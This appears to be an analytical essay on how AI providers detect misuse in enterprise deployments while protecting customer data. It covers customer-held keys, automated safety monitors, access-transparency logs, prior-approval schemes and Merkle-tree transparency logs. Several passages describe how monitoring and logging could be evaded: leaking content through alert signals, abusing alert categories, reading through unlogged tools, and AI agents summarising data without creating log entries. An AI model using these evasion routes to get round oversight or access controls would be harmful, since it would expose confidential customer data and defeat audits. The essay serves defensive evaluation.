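Any system that detects such patterns has to keep some data from one request to the next, as Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). The data may be whole transcripts or something smaller, such as counts or summaries, but it has to be stored somewhere, and a detailed summary of a contract can be nearly as sensitive as the contract.

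Automated systems also raise false alarms. Suppose ten of a customer's million conversations involve serious misuse. A classifier that catches nine of the ten, and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand, would produce about 1,009 alerts, fewer than one in a hundred of them genuine. These numbers are invented, but searches for something rare usually have this problem. Somebody has to read the flagged conversations to find the nine.

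Under the June terms, the reviewer worked for the provider. Anthropic reports that many customers accepted the value of monitoring but needed their own staff to do the reviewing, because strict rules govern who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. Adding Anthropic as another company that stores sensitive data would also have required them to notify their own customers and update contracts.

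Review by the customer works well when an outsider has stolen the customer's credentials, because the customer wants to stop the thief. It also works reasonably well when one of the customer's employees misuses the model and the security team is honest. It fails when the customer is the attacker, because nobody in that company will report the attack. The provider then has to act on the alert alone or demand the transcripts, which the attacker can delete if they are stored in its own account. A provider that moves review to the customer gives up some ability to investigate in return for confidentiality.

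### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards keeps stored prompts and responses in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's key. The customer's access policy determines who can open them, and the customer's audit log can record each retrieval. Anthropic's monitoring software has standing permission to read the stored data.

This can record reads that the key log misses. To open the stored conversation at 10:20, the provider's employee in the earlier example would have to retrieve the file from the bank's account, which could leave a log entry even if the storage system did not need to request the key again. The bank must first switch on this logging, because neither Amazon nor Google records reads of individual stored files by default. It also costs extra, and a large customer may produce an enormous number of entries.

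Most of those entries will come from the monitoring software itself. According to Anthropic, the software analyses a "rolling window" of traffic, the most recent stretch of stored activity, for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen credentials. Metz describes occasional 15-minute scans by Anthropic software that the cloud service runs. The bank should expect the monitoring identity to read its conversations regularly. If the software normally opens each file a fixed number of times, the bank could look for files with more reads than that. But someone who had altered the software could copy a conversation during a normal scan, leaving only the usual entries in the log.

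Anthropic has not published the length of the window, which Help Net Security notes is important for estimating what an attacker could hide by spacing out the steps. Help Net Security also notes that Anthropic has never argued that detection requires exactly 30 days. Still, the rule that customers keep 30 days of data sets a rough limit. If an attacker waits five weeks between two steps, the customer may already have deleted the record of the first.

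When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a file called a Safety Case. According to Abdullahi, the file includes harm categories, the status of the case and the identifiers of flagged transcripts. It contains no prompts or responses, so the customer's security team looks up the transcripts in its own storage, reviews them and reports back to Anthropic.

Anthropic's September announcement emphasised that flags go directly to the customer, and Help Net Security concluded that nobody at Anthropic reads them. But Metz later reported that Anthropic also receives an alert, without access to the related data, and Abdullahi reported that it receives monitoring metadata. Neither report contradicts the promise that staff cannot read the conversations. The metadata could still reveal, for example, that a particular bank had a suspected credential theft on a particular day, which some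 customers would consider confidential.

Customers of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can have different protections, because the September design makes customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review three separate options. A company could adopt the keys and leave its data in Anthropic's storage, or move the data to its own storage without choosing fully automated review. Someone who hears that a supplier uses the product should ask which of the three options the supplier has enabled.

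Zero data retention here still leaves a copy of the data with the customer. A bank that previously had true zero retention now stores 30 days of its employees' prompts in its own account. Its own administrators might read them, a hacker might steal them, and a court might order the bank to hand them over. These new risks are probably worth accepting for a bank that worried mainly about the provider's staff.

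The rollout is incomplete. In September, Anthropic planned to support Claude Code, Claude Enterprise, the Claude Platform, Claude Platform on AWS, Amazon Bedrock, Google's Agent Platform and Microsoft Foundry. Help Net Security reports that the public beta covers the Claude Platform, Claude Platform on AWS, Bedrock and Claude on Google Cloud, with Microsoft Foundry to follow. Its list does not include Claude Code or Claude Enterprise. Customers can use Amazon's or Google's storage, but not yet Microsoft's. More than 100 customers helped with the design, but Abdullahi names only Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe as having evaluated the system in private testing. The other customers' comments on how well it protects them are mostly about what was planned.

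### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's system has the same purpose. In zero-retention deployments, content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. In August, OpenAI was also developing an option to store content on its own infrastructure, encrypted under keys the customer controls.

The two options give the customer different evidence, although OpenAI presents them as equally private. A customer that stores the content itself can log each time OpenAI's software retrieves a file. If OpenAI stores the content, the customer has only its key log, which misses decryptions that use a cached data key. Customer storage is therefore the better option for detecting staff access, though it is more work to run.

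When the automated checks find a risk, OpenAI receives a signal with only the category and severity of the suspected misuse. The customer receives the full alert and can investigate with its own records. OpenAI can take enforcement action based on the signal, and a customer that disagrees can choose to share the relevant content in an appeal. However, a customer may feel strong pressure to share it, for example if it is a hospital that needs its suspended access restored that day.

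In August, Gogia said in CBINEWS that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted to keep the alert and leave the case with the customer. Anthropic has since moved much closer to OpenAI's position with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Gogia also said that zero retention moves the burden of investigation without removing it, which now applies to both companies' customers.

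The exception for suspected child sexual abuse images has a purpose few customers would object to, but it requires a system that can show flagged images to OpenAI's staff, even in zero-retention deployments. Software decides which images to flag, and it will sometimes be wrong. Staff could end up looking at clinical photographs that a children's hospital sent to the model. Customers should ask who can change the filter's settings, whether they will be told about each image it flags, and what happens to the harmless ones.

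The Next Web notes that the system also does not extend to consumer ChatGPT plans, which never had zero data retention. It therefore does not protect a contract that an employee pastes into a personal account.

### From "no copy of the key" to "no access"

OpenAI argues that its personnel "cannot access the underlying content" because they have no copy of the customer's keys. Anthropic reasons similarly, combining customer-held keys with a promise that only automated systems read the data.

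The conclusion is sound for a stored file, except when data keys remain in memory. But the customer has also given the monitoring software standing permission to decrypt. Whoever controls that software can therefore decrypt data without a copy of the key.

As on an inference server, an employee with enough control could copy the machine's memory or make the software save what it reads. The monitoring system also gives that employee two new options:

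- Take the credentials that the software uses and retrieve files from another machine. The customer's log might then contain an unfamiliar network address, which helps only if the customer knows which addresses to expect.
- Change what the software reports, so that content leaves inside the safety signal.

Limiting what a signal can contain helps most against leaks through the signal itself. Suppose a signal can name one of 16 categories and one of four severities. There are 64 possible signals, so each carries at most 6 bits. A page of 2,000 characters, at 8 bits per character, contains 16,000 bits. An employee would need about 2,700 signals to send it out, and a customer that received a copy of every signal would notice so many. If the signal had a free-text field for comments, one signal could carry the whole page.

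An employee who can define new alert categories could use the monitoring system as a search tool. With a category for "conversations that mention a merger with this company", a single alert could confirm a secret merger without anyone reading the transcript. The customer is safer if the list of categories is fixed and public, the provider announces changes in advance, and the customer can see exactly what the provider received each time.

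Providers find it hard to keep to fixed lists because attackers change their methods and the classifiers have to change in response. Each update could also change what the software saves or sends. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali argues that encryption and hardware protection can support strong safeguards without routine human access, and lists software updates, trust boundaries, appeals and incidents among the remaining challenges. He leads the OpenAI team that builds this kind of infrastructure, so his list is a fair guide to what customers should ask about. An outsider who checked the software in September can't tell whether the same version ran in October without evidence of which version ran when. Remote attestation, a statement signed by the hardware about the software it has loaded, is meant to provide that evidence.

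*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggests that anyone who sends private data to a model should ask where the provider stores it, how long it keeps it and what it does with it. With customer-owned storage, the first two questions have good answers. The third depends on who can change or inspect the software that reads the data, and neither company has published enough for an outsider to judge that. OpenAI's promised white paper would be the natural place for this information, but no public copy has turned up. Gogia considers the architecture entirely feasible and thinks the difficulty is verification, which seems right.

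Under Anthropic's arrangement with the cloud companies, Amazon runs the monitoring software on Bedrock, so an Anthropic engineer who added code to copy conversations would still have to get the text out of Amazon's systems. Amazon could make this harder by inspecting each update before running it and by blocking any outgoing message that doesn't fit the alert format. A buyer should ask whether Amazon does either.

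The division of labour protects much less against Amazon's own staff, because Amazon usually also provides the storage, the key service and the logs that a Bedrock customer would check. If the monitoring system can work with a key manager outside Amazon, the customer would have one record of key use that Amazon's employees could not alter and one way to refuse decryption that they could not override.

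## Access logs that the provider writes about its own staff

Only the provider knows which person, if any, caused a request in the bank's key log or storage log. Some providers therefore keep an access log, a record of their own staff viewing customer content, and show each customer the entries about its data, called access events. But the customer normally has nothing to check these entries against, because the provider writes them about itself.

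### How a view becomes an event

Reviewers and engineers usually read customer content through internal tools that find and display conversations. According to Google Cloud (2020), its administrators sign in on a trusted device with a physical security key and enter a justification, such as a support ticket. The tool checks the justification and the employee's role before it opens the data, and some tools also require a second employee's authorization. Google logs the access along with the justification.

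Anthropic's version is called Access Transparency. Anthropic says its internal tools create a log entry whenever someone uses them to view covered content. The entry goes to the customer's activity feed, a list of account events that the customer's software downloads through Anthropic's Compliance API. Customers must request Access Transparency, and Anthropic checks whether they are eligible.

A careful design would store the event before displaying the message. If the tool displays the message first, a crash or lost connection can leave the read unlogged, and an employee who knew this could cut the connection on purpose. Anthropic does not document which order its tools use. In its sample event, the recording time is about three seconds after the access time, but a sample written for a manual is weak evidence about the real system. A buyer should ask what the tool does when it cannot record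 an event.

### What an event contains

| Field | Content | What the customer still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Time of access | When the employee opened the message | How long the employee read it |
| Time of recording | When Anthropic recorded the event | When the event appeared in the feed |
| Department | The employee's team, such as Safeguards | Which member of the team it was |
| Reason code | One of four fixed codes | The facts behind the reason |
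| Message identifier | The ID that the API returned with the model's response; it can be blank | What the message contained, unless the customer kept a record |
| Organisation and workspace | The account that the content belongs to | Which employee of the customer sent the request |
| Employee's email address | Always blank | Whether two events involve the same person |

Suppose the bank's lawyer sends a contract to Claude at 10:00 on Thursday 12 November. The API returns an answer with an identifier that begins with "msg_". The bank's application saves the identifier with the lawyer's name, the time and the client's file number. At 16:30 on Friday, an Anthropic reviewer opens the message.

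By Tuesday afternoon, the bank's feed should contain an event with Friday's access time, the department "Safeguards", the reason "safety_review" and the identifier. The bank's security team searches its own records for the identifier and finds the lawyer and the contract.

The match works only because the bank saved the identifier. Anthropic's *Audit della Piattaforma Claude per la conformità API* points out that the Compliance API does not record requests to the model. Without its own record, the bank would know only that somebody had read one of perhaps thousands of messages in a workspace. Saving the identifiers takes few resources and is probably the most useful thing a customer can do with this feature.

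Once the bank has found the contract, it can judge whether the stated reason is believable. A classifier could easily have flagged a contract for the sale of a laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens, but if the contract is a lease on a car park, the bank has good grounds to ask Anthropic what happened.

The reason code alone cannot show that a reviewer was dishonest. Anthropic's API reference defines the event as an employee's access "under a permitted access reason", and there is no code for access without a permitted reason. A reviewer who opened the contract out of curiosity would therefore appear under the same code as a colleague who opened it for legitimate work.

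Anthropic does not explain why it withholds employees' identities, but some flagged content presumably comes from criminals, and the people who review it need protection. Without identities, the bank cannot tell whether ten events were ten reviewers doing routine work or one reviewer repeatedly looking at material on the same merger. Anthropic could solve this by giving each reviewer a fixed number, which would reveal repeat visits without revealing a name.

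### Products without a log, and late events

The log covers the features that can run under zero data retention. In practice, this means prompts and responses sent through Anthropic's main programming interface, including traffic from Claude Code with an API key, and through Claude Platform on AWS. Anthropic excludes several products that a business might use:

- Uploaded files, batch requests and applications that Anthropic hosts and that keep stored data.
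- Claude Enterprise seats and the related apps, along with all consumer plans.
- The playground, a testing tool in Anthropic's web console.
- Microsoft Foundry, where the feature is not available.
- Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude on Google Cloud that Google manages. Anthropic refers these customers to the cloud company's own controls.

Anthropic has to store uploaded files and batch requests to provide the service, so staff have more opportunity to read them than to read a discarded prompt. Yet a reviewer who opened an uploaded contract would not create an event in the access log.

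The exclusion of Claude Enterprise probably affects more people. A bank whose lawyers use Claude Enterprise can attach its own encryption key, but the access log doesn't cover their chats, and the key log can't reliably show individual reads. Companies that serve Claude to their own users can't enable the access log either. A bank that uses Claude inside a legal-software product would have to rely on the word of the software company, which would have no log to check.

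New products can also launch before their coverage is clear. On 22 October, Anthropic launched a version of Claude on Google Cloud that it manages itself, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. A month later, Anthropic's coverage table still listed only the version that Google manages.

Coverage can take up to two hours to begin after Anthropic enables the log. Anthropic does not guarantee events for content that customers sent earlier, and advises them to treat the date the log was enabled as the start of reliable coverage. Events arrive within two business days of the access. If someone reads a message on the Friday evening before a long weekend, a bank that uses the log may not find out until Wednesday. The bank could still investigate then, but it would be too late to stop somebody from trading on a secret deal.

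Customers can also miss events that arrive late. An event may become visible up to two business days after it is recorded, so software that checks each night for events recorded that day will skip any that arrive later. Anthropic recommends making each search period overlap the previous one by at least two business days. A bank that ignored this advice could have gaps in its copy of the log even if Anthropic had made no mistakes.

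The log excludes automated processing, such as by safety classifiers. Anthropic also states that "Access Transparency records access; it does not grant or restrict it."

### What changed between June and November

In June, Anthropic listed two reason codes, one for safety reviews and one for responses to incidents affecting the customer. By November it had added two more, "policy_violation_investigation" and "csae_report" (evidence for a report of child sexual abuse or exploitation), which apply when Anthropic preserves content beyond the normal retention period. The published reasons for viewing content are still the original two.

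Anthropic also changed its account of how preservation begins. The June edition said that a preservation event always followed an access event, because preservation began with a human review. The current edition says that an automated safety system can also start preservation. Anthropic dates this revision to 10 July and calls it a clarification, so the June description may already have been wrong when it was published.

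The June rule gave customers a small test of completeness, the property that every access has an entry in the log. If a preservation event appeared with no earlier access event for the same message, an entry was missing. Now the same pattern may instead mean that software preserved the message without human involvement. Customers cannot tell which happened, because no field in a preservation event identifies who or what started it. Anthropic could restore the test by adding such a field.

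The recording time field has also changed. In June, it gave the time an event appeared in the customer's feed, so anyone could calculate the delay from the event itself. It now gives the time Anthropic recorded the event, so a customer that wants to measure delays has to note when each event first arrives. Keeping dated copies of the feed also protects the customer if an entry later changes or disappears. Anthropic now offers a transparency log, in beta, that is meant to reveal such changes.

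### What an empty feed means

Both editions tell customers that "An empty feed means no human at Anthropic has viewed your content." This is true only if several conditions hold:

- The content went through a covered product after Anthropic enabled the log.
- Enough time has passed for late events to arrive, and the customer's software has collected them.
- Everyone who could have read the content had to use a tool that creates events.
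- The tool created an event each time, and the event reached the feed.
- Anyone who read the content counted as a human at Anthropic.

The bank can check the first two conditions itself but depends on Anthropic for the others. The condition about tools is the hardest to meet. Anthropic's statement about instrumented tools would cover routes such as server memory and backups if "internal tooling" includes debuggers and backup software. If the term refers only to the tools that reviewers use, an empty feed is evidence only about reviewers. Anthropic does not publish a list of the tools.

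The last condition again depends on whether contractors count, because Anthropic uses different terms for the people whose viewing it records, including personnel, reviewers and employees. Amazon's staff may have access to the machines behind Claude Platform on AWS, but they are not humans "at Anthropic".

The formula for empty logs shows that an empty log is weaker evidence about staff who can get around the tools. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a reviewer has improperly read the bank's data, and that 99 per cent of such reads would create an event. An empty log lowers that chance to about 0.11 per cent. Suppose the chance for an administrator is only 1 per cent, but that administrators know ways around the tools, so just 10 per cent of their improper reads would create an event. An empty log lowers that chance only to 0.9 per cent.

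These figures are invented, but the pattern is probably real. Before checking the feed, the bank had more reason to worry about reviewers, but after finding it empty, an improper read by an administrator is about eight times more likely than one by a reviewer. An empty feed is still useful because reviewers probably open far more customer content than anyone else, but the bank learns little from it about the people who could do the most damage.

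Google's white paper distinguished three kinds of log in 2020: records of the customer's own activity, records of administrators' access, and "deployment integrity logs". The deployment logs help Google's security team detect unreviewed software running in sensitive parts of its systems. They might be better evidence, because they could reveal an engineer who avoided the official tools by running a private program to read the data. Google showed customers the first two kinds of log but not the deployment logs.

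Google has a security reason to keep those records private, since they would help an attacker learn how it detects intruders. But they are also the most direct evidence of whether the access log is complete. A provider could let an independent auditor compare them with the customer's feed. A seeded read, in which an employee opens a test message at an agreed time, is easier to arrange, but it tests only the tool the employee uses.

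### When an AI agent does the reading

Suppose an engineer at Anthropic asks an AI agent why some of the bank's requests failed overnight. The agent opens 40 messages and replies that all the failures involved long documents about the bank's planned purchase of a competitor. The engineer now knows about the purchase, although no person opened a message.

Anthropic's documentation does not mention AI agents or summaries. Its description of automated processing refers to a secured pipeline "with no interactive human access". An engineer who types questions to an agent and reads the answers does have interactive access, so the exemption for automated processing arguably shouldn't apply. But events record *manual views* of content, and the engineer has viewed only a summary, so the log might not record this access.

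The log's contents may depend on how Anthropic has connected the agent. If the agent uses the same viewing tool as a human reviewer, the tool would probably create 40 events, and the bank would wrongly think that a person had read all 40 messages. If the agent reads the database directly, there might be no events, even though the agent had read the messages.

A safety team could cause the same problem without trying to hide anything. To save time, it might have agents summarise flagged conversations and have people open only the most serious ones. The feed would then contain fewer events, even though staff might know as much as before about what customers were doing. A customer who saw the drop could easily conclude that its privacy had improved.

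Google has partly addressed this problem. According to Google Cloud's *Understanding and using Access Transparency logs*, the job title "Support Agent" in an entry means that an AI support agent made the access. The entry doesn't give the agent's location, but the customer can count these accesses and compare them with its support cases.

It is less clear how Google would treat an agent that an engineer directs. Google's logs leave out access by its standard automated systems if the code has passed a security and privacy review involving several people. The agent's software might have passed that review, but the engineer's instructions to it would not have. It would be safer for any provider to log an event whenever customer content, or a summary of it, reaches a person, and to mark the event if an agent read the content.

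### Google's log and its exceptions

Google's log is also called Access Transparency, and it covers many cloud services. Google now enables it by default for every Google Cloud organisation, although in July it was still directing customers to instructions for turning the log on. Google Cloud's *Access Transparency and Access Approval* promises entries in near real time, compared with Anthropic's two business days.

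Google does not name the employee either, but it discloses more about them: their job family and employer, the country of their office and the country from which the access came. The employer field could reveal that a contractor was involved. Each entry also identifies the product, the file and the type of operation, along with the case number if the customer had asked for support. Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Transparency* suggests checking that the data staff opened matches the problem in the support case. Customers can't do this when Google starts an investigation itself, because Google does not share its internal ticket numbers.

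Google's "DATA_READ" label means that an employee had permission to read customer data, but Google warns that it doesn't confirm that the employee read any. A single entry is therefore weaker evidence of a read than an Anthropic event. But Google's log is also less likely to miss a read, because Google can create an entry without establishing what the employee looked at.

Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions* lists the other situations in which staff can reach uploaded content without creating an entry:

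- The law forbids Google to tell the customer. An empty log therefore cannot rule out access under a secret court order.
- The customer gave the Google employee access through its own permission settings. A bank that adds a Google consultant to a project has to look in its ordinary audit logs, which must be switched on.
- The access does not target customer data. Google's example is a query for the average size of records in a database that many customers share. This is harmless, but Google decides which queries qualify.
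- The content is only a public identifier or a resource name, such as the name of a storage folder. A folder named after a takeover target could give away the deal, so customers should choose dull names.

Publishing these exceptions makes Google's log look weaker, but it lets customers work out what an empty log means. Anthropic lists the products and automated systems that its log leaves out, but it does not mention secret legal orders, and none of its reason codes covers a legal demand. Anthropic could presumably receive the same kinds of order as Google. It might record the resulting access under another code, or it might be unable to record it at all, so customers should ask which applies.

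Google Cloud's access log covers generative AI on Vertex AI, its platform for building and running models. A bank that uses Claude through Google would need this log, because Anthropic's does not cover that version. Google's list of services does not mention other companies' models separately, so the bank would need to confirm that they are covered. Google (2025) also extended its controls to data in the Gemini app, so a business can get a log for Google's chat assistant but not for Claude Enterprise.

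### Asking the customer first

Google's Access Approval and Microsoft's Customer Lockbox require staff to get the customer's permission before they open data. In the Microsoft 365 version of Lockbox, which also covers conversations with Microsoft's Copilot assistant, Microsoft describes these steps:

1. An engineer who needs to see customer content files a request with the support case number and the expected duration.
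2. A Microsoft manager approves the request.
3. The customer's approver receives an email and has 12 hours to answer. If nobody does, the request expires.
4. If the customer agrees, the engineer gets access for at most four hours, and the audit log records each action.

The audit log identifies the engineer only as "Microsoft Operator". It records the time, network address and operation but leaves the item field blank, so the customer may not learn from the log which document the engineer opened. The version for Azure, Microsoft's cloud, gives customers four days to answer. Microsoft lists a service named only "OpenAI" among those the Azure version supports.

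The main advantage of prior approval is that the customer can refuse. A bank that learns two days later that the provider's staff read a contract can complain, but it cannot undo the disclosure. The time limit is also useful, because an engineer who had permission on Monday cannot return on Thursday without a new approval. Google lets customers withdraw an approval at any time, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Approval*. Microsoft does not allow this during the eight-hour access period in Power Platform, its set of tools for building business applications.

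Prior approval also helps the customer test the log. Suppose the bank approves a request at 14:00 and the engineer later explains how the contents of a particular file caused the fault. The bank knows that somebody opened the file that afternoon. If the log has no entry for that access, the log is incomplete. Google makes the comparison easier by including a reference to the approval in the log entry. A bank with only an after-the-fact log rarely learns of a read in any other way, so it has few chances to catch a missing entry.

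Approval records cannot show access that nobody requested. Microsoft advises customers who want to check its process to compare the notification emails with the request history. This would reveal a request that appeared in only one of them. An engineer who bypassed Lockbox would create neither an email nor a history entry, so the two records would still match.

Google offers a stronger arrangement, in which it can process an access request only after the approval is signed with a key that the customer manages. This prevents a Google employee from forging the customer's consent in the approval system. But Google's software checks the signature, so the signature does not stop someone who can read the data without using that software.

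Lockbox's exceptions are wider than many buyers of AI services may expect. Microsoft does not ask customers for approval in emergencies, for legal demands or when an engineer sees customer data by accident, for example while capturing network traffic to find a fault. Emergencies include urgent investigations of security or abuse incidents. Anthropic's staff may view content for only two reasons, one of which is safety review, so a copy of Lockbox with the same exceptions might give Anthropic's customers little control over the reads they worry about most.

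Google exempts the same kinds of staff access from Access Approval that it leaves out of its access log. It can also approve requests automatically during urgent outages, and it marks these approvals in the log. Google disables automatic approval for certain European and sovereign-cloud customers, which suggests that a provider can operate without it if customers accept that some repairs will take longer.

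Prior approval also gives the customer more work. Somebody at the bank has to be available at night, understand the support case and decide whether the engineer needs the data. An approver who receives many requests may start accepting all of them, leaving the bank with a record of its consent but little control.

Anthropic could adopt part of this system by asking for a customer's approval before staff read messages because of a technical fault affecting that customer. The customer usually wants the fault fixed and can help to explain it. Anthropic has a good reason not to ask permission before investigating a customer for misuse, so it could continue to report safety reviews afterwards. It already uses a separate reason code for incidents, which would let it handle the two cases differently.

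## Logs that reveal alteration, and entries that were never made

A bank that keeps dated copies of its access log can tell when an entry changes, but may have trouble proving it to anyone else. If the bank's copy contains an event that is missing from Anthropic's log, Anthropic could answer that the bank made a mistake or invented the entry. A court would have no obvious way to tell which record was correct. A transparency log, an append-only log that its operator signs, solves this problem. Anthropic now offers one in beta to customers with Access Transparency. It provides strong evidence about events that Anthropic's tools recorded, but it can't show whether there were reads that the tools didn't record.

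### Hash chains

Transparency logs depend on hash functions, which turn a text of any length into a number of fixed length, called its hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

The simplest way to build a log on this is a hash chain. The provider hashes the first entry. For each later entry, it joins the entry to the previous hash and hashes the result. If *e* is an entry and *h* the hash at that point in the chain, then

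*h*₁ = H(*e*₁) and *h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ).

Suppose the chain has 100 entries and the bank has saved *h*₁₀₀. If someone later changes the reason code in entry 40, *h*₄₀ changes, and so does every hash after it. The bank can recalculate the chain and find that the last hash no longer matches the one it saved.

Hash chains are slow to check. To confirm that entry 40 belongs to the chain, the bank needs *h*₃₉ and all 60 later entries. With a million entries, the bank would have to download nearly the whole log to check an early one.

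### A tree of eight entries

A Merkle tree needs far fewer hashes for the same check. The provider hashes each entry separately, joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. With eight entries, numbered from 0 as in Anthropic's log, the tree looks like this:

```
                  R
          /               \
         P                 Q
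       /   \             /   \
      A     B           C     D
     / \   / \         / \   / \
    0   1 2   3       4   5 6   7
```

A is made by joining the hashes of entries 0 and 1 and hashing the result. P is made the same way from A and B, and the root R from P and Q.

Suppose the bank has R and wants to check that entry 5 is in the tree. The provider sends three hashes: the hash of entry 4, D and P. The bank then does the rest itself:

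1. It hashes its own copy of entry 5.
2. It combines the hash of entry 4 with that result to get C.
3. It combines C with D to get Q.
4. It combines P with Q and compares the result with R.

If the two match, entry 5 is in the tree exactly as the bank has it. The three hashes are an inclusion proof. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

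A consistency proof shows that a later log only adds to an earlier one. Suppose the bank saved the log's root, P, when the log had four entries. The log now has eight entries and the root R. The provider sends one hash, Q, and the bank combines P with Q. If the result is R, the first four entries are unchanged.

If someone edits entry 2, its hash changes, and so do B, P and R. To hide the edit from the bank, the provider would need a hash that combines with the *old* P to give the new root, and it has no practical way to find one.

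Deleting entry 2 changes more hashes, because entries 3 to 7 each move one place to the left. Of the seven lettered hashes, only A stays the same. The provider could add a dummy entry at the end to bring the count back to eight, but the root would still be different.

Real logs rarely contain exactly eight entries. A draft protocol from the IETF, which develops internet standards, specifies one permitted tree shape for each number of entries and always adds new entries at the right-hand edge. The bank and the provider therefore compute the same root without having to agree on a shape themselves.

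### Checkpoints

The bank needs a root that the provider cannot later deny having issued, so the provider signs a checkpoint, a short statement of the log's name, the number of entries and the root. Under the specification *tlog checkpoint*, a log must never sign a checkpoint that is inconsistent with one it signed before. If it does, the two signed checkpoints are evidence that anyone can verify. The bank in the opening example could then show a court Anthropic's own signature and an inclusion proof for Friday's event, instead of asking the court to trust the bank's files.

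A saved checkpoint also shows when someone has removed the newest entries. The log then has fewer entries than the checkpoint, so the consistency check fails at once, according to the manual for Quipu-Log, a small logging project. But this protects only the entries that the checkpoint covers. If the bank's latest checkpoint covers six entries, someone with the signing key could replace the next two (entries 6 and 7, counting from zero), and the bank would find no conflict. The bank should therefore collect checkpoints often, ideally every day, even when it expects no new events.

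The provider could also hide recent entries by continuing to send an old checkpoint. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes a service he built that looks up people's encryption keys by email address and uses a transparency log to keep its operator honest. The first version did not check whether the checkpoint was recent. He recommends checking the timestamps that independent witnesses add when they countersign, which took about 15 lines of code.

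### Split views and witnesses

Consistency proofs on their own can't reveal a split view, in which a log's operator shows different versions to different readers. Suppose an auditor compares Anthropic's internal records with the transparency log, and the bank checks the same log for suspicious reads. A dishonest operator could show the auditor nine entries, matching the internal records, and show the bank only eight. Each version can grow without contradicting itself, so the auditor and the bank would both receive valid proofs indefinitely.

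They could catch the operator by comparing checkpoints. If both have a checkpoint for the same number of entries and the roots differ, the log has split. Comparing checkpoints is easy for a bank and its auditor, who can email each other once a month, but hard for the millions of users of a messaging service.

Witnesses make the comparison automatic. A witness is an independent party that keeps the latest checkpoint it has approved. When the operator presents a new one, the witness asks for a consistency proof and countersigns only if the proof is valid. Suppose the bank's and the auditor's software both require countersignatures from two of three witnesses. Any two such pairs share a member, so a split view would need at least one witness to countersign both versions, which an honest witness would refuse to do.

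The reader's software has to require the countersignatures, or the operator could leave them out. Sigsum is a logging system with witnesses, and its *Getting started* guide has users delete the countersignatures from a valid proof and confirm that verification then fails.

Witnesses see only the log's size and some hashes, so a bank's access events could stay confidential. The internet company Cloudflare already audits logs of users' encryption keys, a commercial precedent for outside checks on a log of sensitive data, and publishes a tool that lets anyone check its work. Cloudflare's *Monitor the auditor* uses WhatsApp's log as its example. Cloudflare checks the log's proofs and confirms that each numbered version is unique, which guards against split views.

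### Anthropic's transparency log

Anthropic keeps a separate transparency log for each organisation. Once the log exists, Anthropic adds every access event it records and every preservation event, which reports that Anthropic has kept content beyond the normal period. The customer can check inclusion and consistency proofs on its own machines. If someone broke into the systems that deliver the feed and changed an event, that event would no longer match the log. Events recorded before the log was created lack this protection.

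Each event in the log is numbered by position, starting from 0. The bank can use these numbers to check for missing events, although Anthropic does not spell out this test. If the bank's feed contains events 39, 40 and 42, event 41 is late or missing. Event 41 could be a preservation event, so the bank has to download both types before it looks for gaps. Events can take two business days to arrive, so only a gap that lasts longer is suspicious. The bank should also compare the highest number with the size in the latest checkpoint, because a missing event at the end leaves no gap.

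Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* advises anyone who checks a log's contents to download every entry rather than search it, because a log cannot prove that a search returned all the matches.

The proofs do not cover every field in an event. Anthropic states that the log does not commit to the UUID, one of two identifiers for a workspace. Suppose the bank has one workspace for planned mergers and another for canteen menus. Someone could change the UUID in the feed so that a read from the mergers workspace appeared to come from the canteen workspace, and the inclusion proof would still succeed. The bank could detect the change by looking up the message identifier in its own records, if the log commits to that identifier.

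Anthropic's overview of the feature leaves the full list of committed fields to a separate verification guide. It describes the log as signed but does not say who controls the signing key, and it does not mention witnesses. A buyer should look for all three in the guide. Control of the signing key matters most if the administrators who hold it also run the access log, because they could then rewrite an event and sign the new version. Only someone who had kept an earlier checkpoint would catch the change.

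A customer who may need to prove something years later has to keep more than a list of events:

- The events exactly as they arrived, because the customer must hash the same text to repeat the check.
- The inclusion proof for each event and the signed checkpoint that goes with it.
- The public key that verifies Anthropic's signatures, with a record of when and where the customer obtained it.

These files are small, and the customer should store them outside Anthropic's systems, where a deletion at Anthropic cannot reach them.

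### A read with no entry

Suppose the bank's transparency log has eight entries on Friday morning. That afternoon, an administrator at Anthropic reads the bank's contract in a debugging tool that does not create access events. On Saturday the log still has eight entries and the same root, and it is identical to the log that would exist if the administrator had not read the contract. Every inclusion proof succeeds, and so does the consistency proof from any earlier checkpoint.

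In this example, an entry was never made. Checking the log cannot reveal this, because nobody altered what was recorded. The table separates this kind of failure, omission, from the others.

| Failure | Signature | Consistency proof | Witnesses | Copies the customer kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits an entry | Detects it only if the editor lacks the signing key | Detects it if a saved checkpoint covers the entry | Detect it if they countersigned a checkpoint covering the entry | Detect it and preserve the original wording |
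| Someone deletes an entry | Detects it only if the person lacks the signing key | Detects it if a saved checkpoint covers the entry | Detect it if they countersigned a checkpoint covering the entry | Detect it if the entry had already arrived |
| The operator shows a split view | Proves it once readers compare checkpoints | Does not detect it | Detect it if enough of them are honest | Detect it if readers compare them |
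| The tool never creates an entry | Does not detect it | Does not detect it | Do not detect it | Do not detect it |

Transparency.dev warns that logs can also contain lies, and that people often run only some of the necessary checks before treating a log as verified. If a reviewer opens data out of curiosity but gives "safety_review" as the reason, the false entry still has a valid inclusion proof.

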